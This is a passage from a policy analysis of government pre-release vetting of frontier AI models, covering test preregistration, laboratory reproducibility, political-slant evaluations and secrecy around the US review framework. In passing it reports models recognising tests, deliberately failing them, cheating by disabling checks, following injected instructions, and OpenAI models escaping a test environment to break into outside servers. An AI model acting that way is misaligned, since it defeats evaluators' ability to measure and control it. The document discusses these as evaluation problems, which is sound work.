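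Naming the tests in advance removes the choice of which results count. If the standard specifies that only test 7 counts, the chance of a false alarm is 5% however many other tests the evaluators run, and they can't use a reassuring result on test 12 to clear a dangerous model. If all 20 tests cover dangers serious enough to justify a hold, the standard has to control the overall rate of false alarms. It could require much stronger evidence from each test, cutting the false-alarm rate per test from 5% to 0.25%. The overall rate would then be about 5%, but under standard assumptions each test's chance of detecting a real danger would fall from 80% to about 37%. If the standard instead required any alarm to be confirmed by repeating the test with fresh tasks, the overall rate of false alarms would be the same and the chance of detection would be 64%. The repeats would add little work, since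 a harmless model would set off only one of the 20 tests on average.

AISI already preregisters its tests, and the international network describes this as best practice. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* is a strict example. Its researchers locked their prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts before collecting data, in a system that records every later change, so nobody could reword a criterion unnoticed after an inconvenient result.

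A standard can also set the test plan before the model exists. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered their full protocol on 25 March 2026, along with the criteria for which future models would count. They applied it to six models that four companies released afterwards. A vetting body that did this could show that nobody had designed the test with a particular model in mind. It could update its tests twice a year and apply each new version only to models that developers submit later.

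Preregistration could also make evaluators miss dangers they didn't anticipate. They should stay free to explore, but before an unexpected finding can justify a hold, they should run a second test on fresh tasks and give the same tasks to the comparator models.

### Models that recognise tests

Setting thresholds on test scores assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would in use. A model that recognised a test could behave better than usual or hide what it can do, and its score would then understate the danger. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) checked whether models could recognise a test in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which examined whether models would sabotage safety research. They asked the models to distinguish records of AISI staff using an AI coding tool from records produced by their test system, and the models did little better than chance. This is mildly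 reassuring, but the researchers still listed test awareness as a limitation, and newer models may be better at spotting the difference.

Test awareness also gives officials a new kind of discretion. An official who dislikes a developer can dismiss any good result by suggesting that the model detected the test. This is hard to refute because, according to the network's guidance, a model may detect a test without mentioning it. The standard should therefore specify what counts as evidence of detection, such as statements in the model's reasoning, and what evaluators should do when they find it. They might remove the cues that revealed the test and run it again. They should search for this evidence in the same way for every model, including those that score badly.

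Cheating, by contrast, raises scores. Models have looked up answers online, found solution files that testers left behind and disabled checks they were failing. If evaluators read the transcripts of one company's model closely and discard such successes, but only skim another's, the second model will look more dangerous.

### What the current guidance covers

In January 2026 CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and says it covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. The international network's July guidance builds on this draft and adds detail on elicitation. Such guidance would settle many of the choices above if evaluators had to follow it. A vetting law could require them to, provided the law specified a dated version.

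However, the network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and most of the special problems of testing AI agents, which are the parts of vetting most likely to decide a difficult case. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another NIST draft, takes a more flexible approach, with a four-stage method for building customised assessments. This is helpful to a bank choosing software, but a neutral standard has to prevent the test from being customised for each model.

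The guidance is not entirely free of politics either. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part in the network to advance practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network's technical advice does not obviously favour American companies, but a government that writes such aims into its measurement work will find it harder to persuade foreign developers that its tests are neutral.

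### Whether two laboratories would agree

The public record doesn't yet show that a second evaluator could reproduce a vetting result for a frontier model. The network has published three joint exercises. Adan and colleagues examined every institute's role in them and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In the third, Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the other institutes mostly translated tasks, graded answers and analysed results. France and South Korea also ran variations of their own, and the United States did not take part. Seah and colleagues say they wanted to understand the methods and that the scores were not their main focus. The exercise shows that governments can work from a common protocol, but not that they would independently reach the same verdict.

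Outsiders can rarely check the developers' results either. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that companies typically publish scores and selected examples, but not enough information for anyone to rerun the tests. Key sections of Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview were blacked out. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators only when it decides deeper testing is warranted, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

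Two laboratories can score the same model differently by chance. If each gave it a different sample of 50 similar tasks, and its true success rate was 54%, their scores could easily differ by up to 20 percentage points. To find out whether the laboratories themselves disagree, both would have to test the same version of the model on the same tasks, with the same budget and scoring rules, and without seeing each other's results. Under ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories are already expected to compare their results with those of others where they can.

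A vetting body could run such a trial on a few models already on sale before using any threshold to hold back a new one. If the two laboratories' scores typically differed by eight points, a model that crossed the threshold by three points in one laboratory might well have passed in the other, so the standard should treat its result as uncertain.

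## Deciding whether a model's political views should be tested

Even if two laboratories agreed exactly on how left-wing a chatbot sounds, a government would still have to decide whether that was its concern. A viewpoint test measures the political opinions or slant in a model's answers rather than its dangerous capabilities. The US vetting order of June 2026 covers only hacking and uses no such tests. But the US government sets political conditions on the models it buys, and CAISI has tested Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. China goes further and tests political content before a public chatbot can launch.

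### Buying a model and allowing its release

A government that declines to buy a model because of its politics is acting as a customer, and the developer can still sell to everyone else. If the government bars the model's release on the same grounds, nobody can get it until officials accept its answers, which gives those officials power over speech. In the United States, such a bar would also be much harder to defend under the First Amendment than a refusal to buy.

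The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), which Trump signed on 23 July, allows agencies to buy only large language models that developers built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order also says that officials should be reluctant to regulate how models work when companies sell them to private customers.

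The order cites some real failures, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. Any buyer could reject that as inaccurate without taking a political position. The second principle is less even-handed, because its only example of a dogma is one that the president's opponents tend to favour. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asked what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice. Yet the exception for visible judgements is broad. Suppliers can comply by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, so a company could arguably sell the government an openly progressive or openly conservative model.

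A purchase condition can still affect the public. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) noted that the government buys enough for its terms to influence the whole industry, and a developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions may retrain the one it sells to everybody. An agency could instead add instructions to its own copy, which requires no retraining and leaves the public's version unchanged. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) found that users saw models' answers as more neutral when the researchers instructed the models to take a neutral stance. A condition that reaches beyond the agency's copy is more than a term of purchase, as when Hegseth barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic.

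### What a supplier must show

In a memorandum dated 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies how to apply the principles. The memorandum's version of the second principle leaves out the words "such as DEI".

Every supplier of a language model has to provide four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
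- a model, system or data card, which summarises the training, known risks and test scores;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps for a chatbot that will serve the public, can ask about training, system prompts and content filters. It can also ask for the methods and results of the supplier's bias tests, such as the memorandum's example of testing with pairs of prompts on political topics. The agency can also ask whether anyone modified the model to comply with a foreign government's regulations. The answer could reveal Chinese censorship, but the question would also cover changes made for the EU's AI Act.

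The memorandum gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and it lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It is a purchasing rule and does not cover regulation of AI outside government.

The memorandum doesn't define a neutral score or specify how many bad answers make a violation, yet a supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and, under the order, have to pay for its model's removal. Hickok (2026), by contrast, criticised the memorandum in Lawfare for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and applying little scrutiny to existing contracts. Both gaps leave room for favouritism, because an agency could accept one company's self-assessment and make another company fix the same kind of answer.

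The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, then tried to write the principles into a standard clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all contracts for AI capabilities. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the draft again named DEI as a dogma and let the government suspend a system until satisfied that the supplier had fixed any problem.

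GSA's revised proposed clause of 17 June covers contractors that process government data through language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). Contractors would have to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" in accordance with the principles (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026), and the government would have the right to evaluate models and require corrections (PubKGroup, 2026). CGP (2026), a coalition of contractors, objected in August that most contractors only use or integrate other companies' models and can't guarantee their neutrality. That seems right, since a reseller can't retrain a model. If the clause specified a test and a score, a reseller could at least ask the developer for the result.

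### How testers measure slant

Many earlier tests gave models a political quiz with fixed answers. In 2026, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the furthest left in a ranking based on one such test, while its older GPT-4o was among the most moderate. The commenter doubted that asking a model to agree or disagree with short statements shows much about how it treats people in conversation. Three studies from 2025 used open-ended answers instead.

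| | Anthropic's test | OpenAI's test | Stanford study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,350 mirrored pairs on 150 topics | About 500 questions: five slants on each of 100 topics | Questions on 30 political topics |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking | 10,007 Americans |
| Main result | Share of pairs that the model treats equally | Bias score from 0 to 1 | Slant that users perceive, and its direction |

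Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the paired-prompt method. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives the example of asking a model in one prompt to argue that the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and in another to argue that it weakens healthcare. A model might answer the first with three paragraphs full of statistics and the second with four bullet points and a warning that many experts disagree.

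In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a language model grades the two answers. It compares their evidence and persuasiveness and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". If it gives these options probabilities of 70%, 5% and 25%, the pair counts as uneven, because only the probability of "similarly helpful" matters and 25% is below the 50% cut-off. The grader also rates each answer separately for refusal and hedging. The warning about experts would raise the second answer's hedging score, which runs from 1 (a confident argument) to 5 (an answer so qualified that its position is hard to find).

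The even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that always argued better for Democrats could get the same score as one that favoured each party half the time. Two equally useless answers might also score as even-handed, which is one reason to measure refusals separately.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. With a pass mark of 95%, Opus 4.1 would have passed and Sonnet 4.5 would have failed by one point, though Anthropic itself treats the top four models as similar. In a comparable exercise, human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Claude, Grok and Llama were also tested with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini were tested without them.

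Anthropic was using Claude to grade competitors' models, so it repeated the grading with GPT-5 to check the results. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs of answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that their scores differed most for Llama 4, which also had the worst score. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven.

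OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests how models answer questions with different political slants. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the most heated conservative one opens with the claim that the country is being invaded. The grader checks answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Bias scores reached 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, both older models, and were about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models. Heated liberal questions produced more biased answers than heated conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any political bias, but few of the questions people ask are politically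 slanted, so this estimate is little evidence of how the model handles the ones that are.

Westwood and colleagues asked the public to judge answers from 24 models. They collected 180,126 assessments and found that users saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans perceived a stronger slant, but Democrats also noticed one in models from seven of the eight companies. For example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba said the death penalty should be abolished because human life is always valuable. Its answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and users rated it as left-leaning.

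These methods can produce very different results for the same company. Grok did well in Anthropic's test, but the Stanford respondents placed xAI's models second furthest to the left. In a later round, which Hall described in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Grok came first. Differences between model versions may explain some of this, but differences between the questions probably explain more. Anthropic mostly asked models to help with one side and then the other, while the Stanford team asked open questions, such as whether to keep the death penalty. A model can argue either side well on request and still lean one way on open questions.

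Hall also objects to companies using their own models as judges. Those models may share the bias they are meant to detect, and his team found that their verdicts often differ from the public's. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this objection. In that study, models classified news articles by slant. They often labelled neutral articles left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Grading a pair of chatbot answers is a different task, but this is a poor record for a judge of political slant. Sakhawat and colleagues also argue that a single left–right scale is not enough to describe a model.

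### Why neutrality can only be approximated

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher et al., 2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral, a problem that better graders would not fix. Training data contains some views more often than others, developers decide which answers to reward, and users bring their own assumptions. People also disagree about where the neutral point lies, so an answer about public health insurance that sounds moderate in London may sound radical in Texas.

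They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz to reply that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they describe eight techniques for getting closer to it. Some apply to a single answer, such as declining the question or setting out several reasonable views. Others apply to the whole system, such as publishing how it handles political topics. The last relies on a market in which people could choose among models with different leanings.

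Every technique for keeping a model neutral has a drawback. Refusing political questions avoids favouring anyone but doesn't help users, and setting out the reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeted memes had done more harm to society, and Gemini left the matter to individual judgement. Hall uses the episode to show that neutrality and truth can conflict, which is a problem for an order that demands both. Hall also told Harrison that a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo, which is itself a kind of slant.

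Developers have to choose among these techniques anyway, and users who dislike the result can go elsewhere. If an official chooses for every model on the market, users lose that option. A viewpoint threshold is therefore different in kind from a hacking threshold. Evaluators can argue about how many simulated networks a model must break into to count as dangerous, but they can establish whether it broke into one.

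### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The US government's best-known viewpoint test is part of a technical report. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in September 2025. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In simulations, agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

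CAISI then tested for political narratives with 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The headline result was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, but the underlying rates were low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. In English, that is two or three extra answers per hundred, on questions that CAISI chose for their sensitivity.

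Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He complained that CAISI used private benchmarks that outsiders can't rerun, left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and never tested American models for American bias. Hartford makes uncensored open models, so he has a stake in the argument, and he overstates parts of it. For example, one of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open too. But the official presentation helped his case, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the release to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

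His point about American bias is the strongest. CAISI gave every model the same questions, but they covered only one government's narratives. An American model that repeated the US government's official line on a disputed war would not have been marked down. The Stanford respondents, who judged answers about American politics, saw DeepSeek's models as close to neutral. Whoever writes the questions can therefore largely determine which company looks biased. A fairer test would ask every model about subjects that are sensitive for each government with a major developer under its jurisdiction.

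There is also a good case for the evaluation. The president's AI plan had publicly told CAISI to look for foreign influence in Chinese models. Nobody used the result to hold up a release, and DeepSeek's models were already free to download. The result's immediate use was in purchasing. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, who hoped the report would build support for banning DeepSeek from government devices.

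Researchers outside the US government have found similar behaviour:

- Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, in *Guided Intelligence*, tested China-linked models from ten companies and found subtle guidance on religion, culture and other topics, well beyond the familiar forbidden subjects.
- CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* asked about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, the Chinese model Kimi switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter.
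- CEPA, a think tank, describes an audit of seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details.

Seven questions are too few to establish a rate, but together these studies make it hard to dismiss CAISI's finding as invented. They also show that an English-only test would miss a lot. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so these figures can't be compared with its earlier ones for DeepSeek.

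CAISI's next DeepSeek report was closer to what vetting needs. The May report covers the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro and includes no political test (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, and it reported that the Chinese model was cheaper than the American comparison model on five of the seven it compared on cost. Reporting a result that favours the Chinese model makes CAISI's unfavourable results easier to believe.

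### China's published standard

China makes political content part of the approval process. Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and avoid anything that could "incite subversion of state power", according to a US House committee report that Taiwan News summarised. A company must complete the security assessment introduced in 2023 and file its service with the regulator before launching a public chatbot that could influence opinion.

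The country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published detailed requirements for the assessment in February 2024. They became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of core socialist values, includes terrorism and obscenity as well as damage to the national image, and its last item is any other content that the law prohibits. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in services that need high accuracy.

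The 2024 document also specifies three banks of questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum random sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third question bank prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every political question. It includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, which the model must answer acceptably.

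This standard is more precisely drafted than anything the US government has published about slant. Its rules are set before a model is built, apply to every company, and specify sample sizes and pass rates. In practice, though, officials keep a good deal of discretion. An employee of one Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company failed its first review without a clear reason and had to guess what to change. Even if the regulator explained every decision and two laboratories always reached the same score, the standard would still decide what people may read about their own government.

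A standard can therefore be published, applied equally and reproducible without being neutral. The risks it names must also be harms that people can recognise whatever they think of the government, such as deaths from an engineered pathogen. Damage to the national image doesn't qualify, because someone must first decide how the nation ought to look. An American standard with 2,000 questions about DEI and a 90% pass rate would have the same defect, whichever party wrote it.

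### Whether slant should affect release

One reason to test models for political slant before release is the number of people they could influence. Hall and his co-authors estimate that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics. Hall argues that users treat a chatbot more like an adviser than a broadcaster and can't easily see the assumptions behind its answers. He cites early research suggesting that such answers can shift people's views on policy. Because there are only a few leading developers, one owner or government could tilt the answers that millions of people receive without those people knowing.

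The United States had a comparable rule for broadcasting. From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, partly on the ground that frequencies were scarce. Many people believe it led stations to avoid controversy instead, and the regulator repealed it in 1987. Frontier developers are also scarce, so the analogy has some force. It suggests that if a political score could delay a launch, the developer would train its model to hedge or refuse, because that is the easiest way to look neutral.

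A more serious objection is that officials would often be judging answers about themselves. Many ministers would benefit if chatbots described their record more kindly, whereas they gain nothing personally from a lenient reading of a pathogen test. The harm from political slant also tends to build up slowly, and people can meanwhile compare models, complain and switch. A government therefore has much less reason to act before release than it does with a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

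Some politically charged dangers belong in vetting, and evaluators can test for them without scoring a model's opinions. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's models tended to write flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, suggests in its title that this may be deliberate, though an accident of training could produce the same flaws. An evaluator can give a model several hundred programming tasks twice, once with such a mention and once without, and compare how often the code is insecure. Similarly, a test of manipulation can measure how far a model shifts people's beliefs when instructed to, using positions from across the political spectrum and counting a shift in any direction.

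Ordinary slant is better left to buyers, researchers and the press. Hall suggests that outside organisations could certify test methods and check what companies publish about their models, without ruling on how each company should settle a contested question. This would be weak protection against a developer that secretly tilted its model towards one candidate just before an election. A pre-release test would be weaker still, because the developer can change the system prompt after approval. Outsiders who repeat the same questions every week would have a better chance of noticing the change.

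A vetting law could state that a model's political views are never grounds for a hold, and bar the office that vets models from running viewpoint tests. CAISI currently does both kinds of work, checking Chinese models for foreign propaganda and testing American models before release. If another agency took over the propaganda work, the government would lose some shared expertise, but a developer awaiting test results would have less reason to wonder whether the evaluators had also noticed its model's answers about the president.

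## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

Most checks on favouritism depend on outsiders seeing the rules, but an evaluator that published everything it held would ruin its own tests and could help criminals.

Publishing test questions would make the tests less reliable, because developers train models on text from the internet, which can include the questions and their answers. A model that has seen the answers scores better than it should. The Chinese company Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. But according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on programming tasks that CAISI had kept private. Similarly, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 looked competitive with leading American models on the benchmarks in its developer's own report but did worse on some other benchmarks.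 Leaked questions could explain these differences, but so could developers reporting only their best results.

Other material is dangerous in itself. A transcript of a successful attack on a model's safeguards shows readers how to repeat it, and a biology test may contain the steps that the safeguards are supposed to hide.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the US vetting framework, argues that Congress can't oversee terms it hasn't seen and courts can't review actions they can't identify. Companies can't find out why officials excluded them, and the public can't tell whether favouritism decided who got access. Secrecy may also slow safety work. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Independent evaluators don't know whether the government's reviews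 test for that kind of failure. By contrast, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident within about six weeks, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day.

### Who should see what

Most of the information outsiders need to judge whether vetting is fair would not help an attacker, so publishing it conflicts less with security than it appears to.

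| Material | Who should see it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered, testing procedure, threshold, decision rule | Everyone | Before testing |
| Scores with margins of error, the decision and the reasons for it | Everyone | When officials decide |
| Full task set, transcripts, elicitation logs, drafts of the findings | Reviewers with security clearance | On request; the public can see harmless tasks after the evaluator retires them |
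| Working bypasses, unrepaired software flaws, instructions for weapons | The testers and whoever must fix the problem | The public can learn of flaws after repair, but never the weapons instructions |

In a dispute, someone outside the testing team must still be able to inspect the last group, perhaps on secure premises. Otherwise an official could hide a weak case by calling the evidence too dangerous to show.

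The threshold is the most contentious item on the public list. A developer that knows a model is allowed to solve at most half the hacking tasks could aim for just under half. If it does this by making the model less dangerous, the rule has worked. If it trains the model to fail the test on purpose, hiding the threshold would help a little, but keeping the tasks private and checking for deliberate failure would help much more. If the threshold is secret, officials can also change it after they see the score.

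Officials can publish their reasons more easily than they tend to suggest. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's Fable in June, it could have announced that the bypass let Fable complete, say, 34 of 50 private hacking tasks, while the best rival on sale completed 21. That would have answered Anthropic's main objection without revealing how the bypass worked.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows that a government evaluator can work this way. It gives scores with error margins for four comparison models and explains which safeguards were switched off for which tests. One of its private tests uses 30 malicious hacking requests. CAISI describes their subjects and how it scored the answers, but doesn't print the requests. AISI similarly publishes the types and difficulty levels of its cyber tasks with the results. Outsiders can't rerun the private parts, but they know what the evaluators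 measured.

### What the US government has withheld

Executive Order 14409 classifies both the cyber benchmark and the threshold for covering a model, and the government will share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order doesn't classify the framework for how developers take part in reviews, and many people expected to read it.

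In early June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal. In a U.S. Senate letter of 26 June 2026, Republican Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, and praised its public work on the weaknesses of Chinese models. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked in August why officials had blocked the reports and why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

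CAISI still published some work during the pause. It released the GLM-5.2 report in July, and NIST's list of CAISI publications in early December also included an assessment of GLM-5.3 and a joint evaluation with AISI. All the models that CAISI has publicly assessed since June appear to be Chinese. Part of the explanation is innocent, since anyone can download those models and no developer's trade secrets are at risk. Still, the public can read about flaws in foreign models but not in the American models whose release the government has influenced.

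The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but declined to say what it contained. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During the government's review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. If the reporting is right, the framework has sensible rules for protecting a company's model but hardly any for deciding whose model to review, and the secrecy may be concealing the lack of a standard as much as any sensitive content.

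Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling". Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) raised the more practical concern that companies may not volunteer for a review they know nothing about.

In a letter dated 3 August 2026, five Democratic U.S. senators asked for answers to nine questions within 30 days. They asked which standards and legal powers the government was using, who made the decisions, and how a company could rebut the evidence against it. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and how they would treat developers with comparable models consistently. The senators requested an unclassified response with a classified annex if necessary, roughly the division in the table above. They accepted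 that the government might have had real security concerns in June.

### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the legal authority. It said it did not want the classified benchmark or threshold. Only one agency addressed the substance of the request in the first three weeks. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". The nonprofit sued on 1 September.

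Two weeks later the White House science office released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found nearly all of the substance blacked out. The pages did show that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On 30 October the government refused to release anything more, despite an agreement it had made with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the details. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page:

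- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, was the only record it cited on legal authority. It withheld this as confidential deliberation and legal advice.
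- The other 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identify trusted partners cleared for early access. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by early November.

In June, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about its partners. The description of the emails suggests that officials had a real say in who got early access, because companies apparently submitted lists of customers and the government told them who was cleared. The earliest email is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch. However, the index doesn't show which company received which email or whether officials rejected anyone.

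### How good the reasons are

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark, which Protect Democracy never asked for. Secrecy is also reasonable for the partner list, at least for a while. A list of organisations that hold an unreleased hacking model would help anyone who wanted to steal it, and a company's customer list is commercially sensitive. But the danger of theft passes once the model goes on general sale. The government could then publish the names of partners that agreed to be named, and it could publish the admission criteria at any time.

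The national security claim is weaker for the framework itself. The exemption covers only properly classified material, and a White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it since then, or may be relying on a few passages about the benchmark. It could black out those passages, but it told the nonprofit that no part of the seven pages could be released separately. The 2015 law mainly protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, so it seems a poor fit for rules that the government wrote.

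The privileges for deliberation and legal advice have a better justification, because officials need to argue about drafts in private. But that doesn't justify withholding a finished framework. The government can also name the statute it relies on without disclosing its lawyers' advice, and attackers would learn nothing useful from it.

### Committing to a test in advance

An evaluator can keep a test secret and still prove later that nobody changed it. The method, which cryptographers call a commitment, works like this:

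1. The evaluator puts the tasks, scoring rules, elicitation budget and decision rule into one file and adds a long random string of characters.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. A widely used one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and it is not feasible to construct a second file with the same one.
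3. Before any developer submits a model, the evaluator publishes the fingerprint in a dated record that it can't alter, such as the government's official journal.
4. Testers run the test, and officials announce the score and the decision.
5. An auditor with the right clearance receives the original file, computes its fingerprint and compares it with the published one. If they match, the auditor rescores the model's answers and checks that the committed rule leads to the decision that officials announced.

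The random string stops outsiders from guessing what the document contains. Without it, if a short document gave only a whole-percentage threshold, an outsider could compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible versions and see which one matched.

The evaluator can also fingerprint each task in a large pool separately, so that in a dispute over one task it can show a court that task and keep the rest secret. To let others check the random draw of tasks, it could select them by applying a formula fixed in advance to the numbers from a public lottery held after the developer submits its model.

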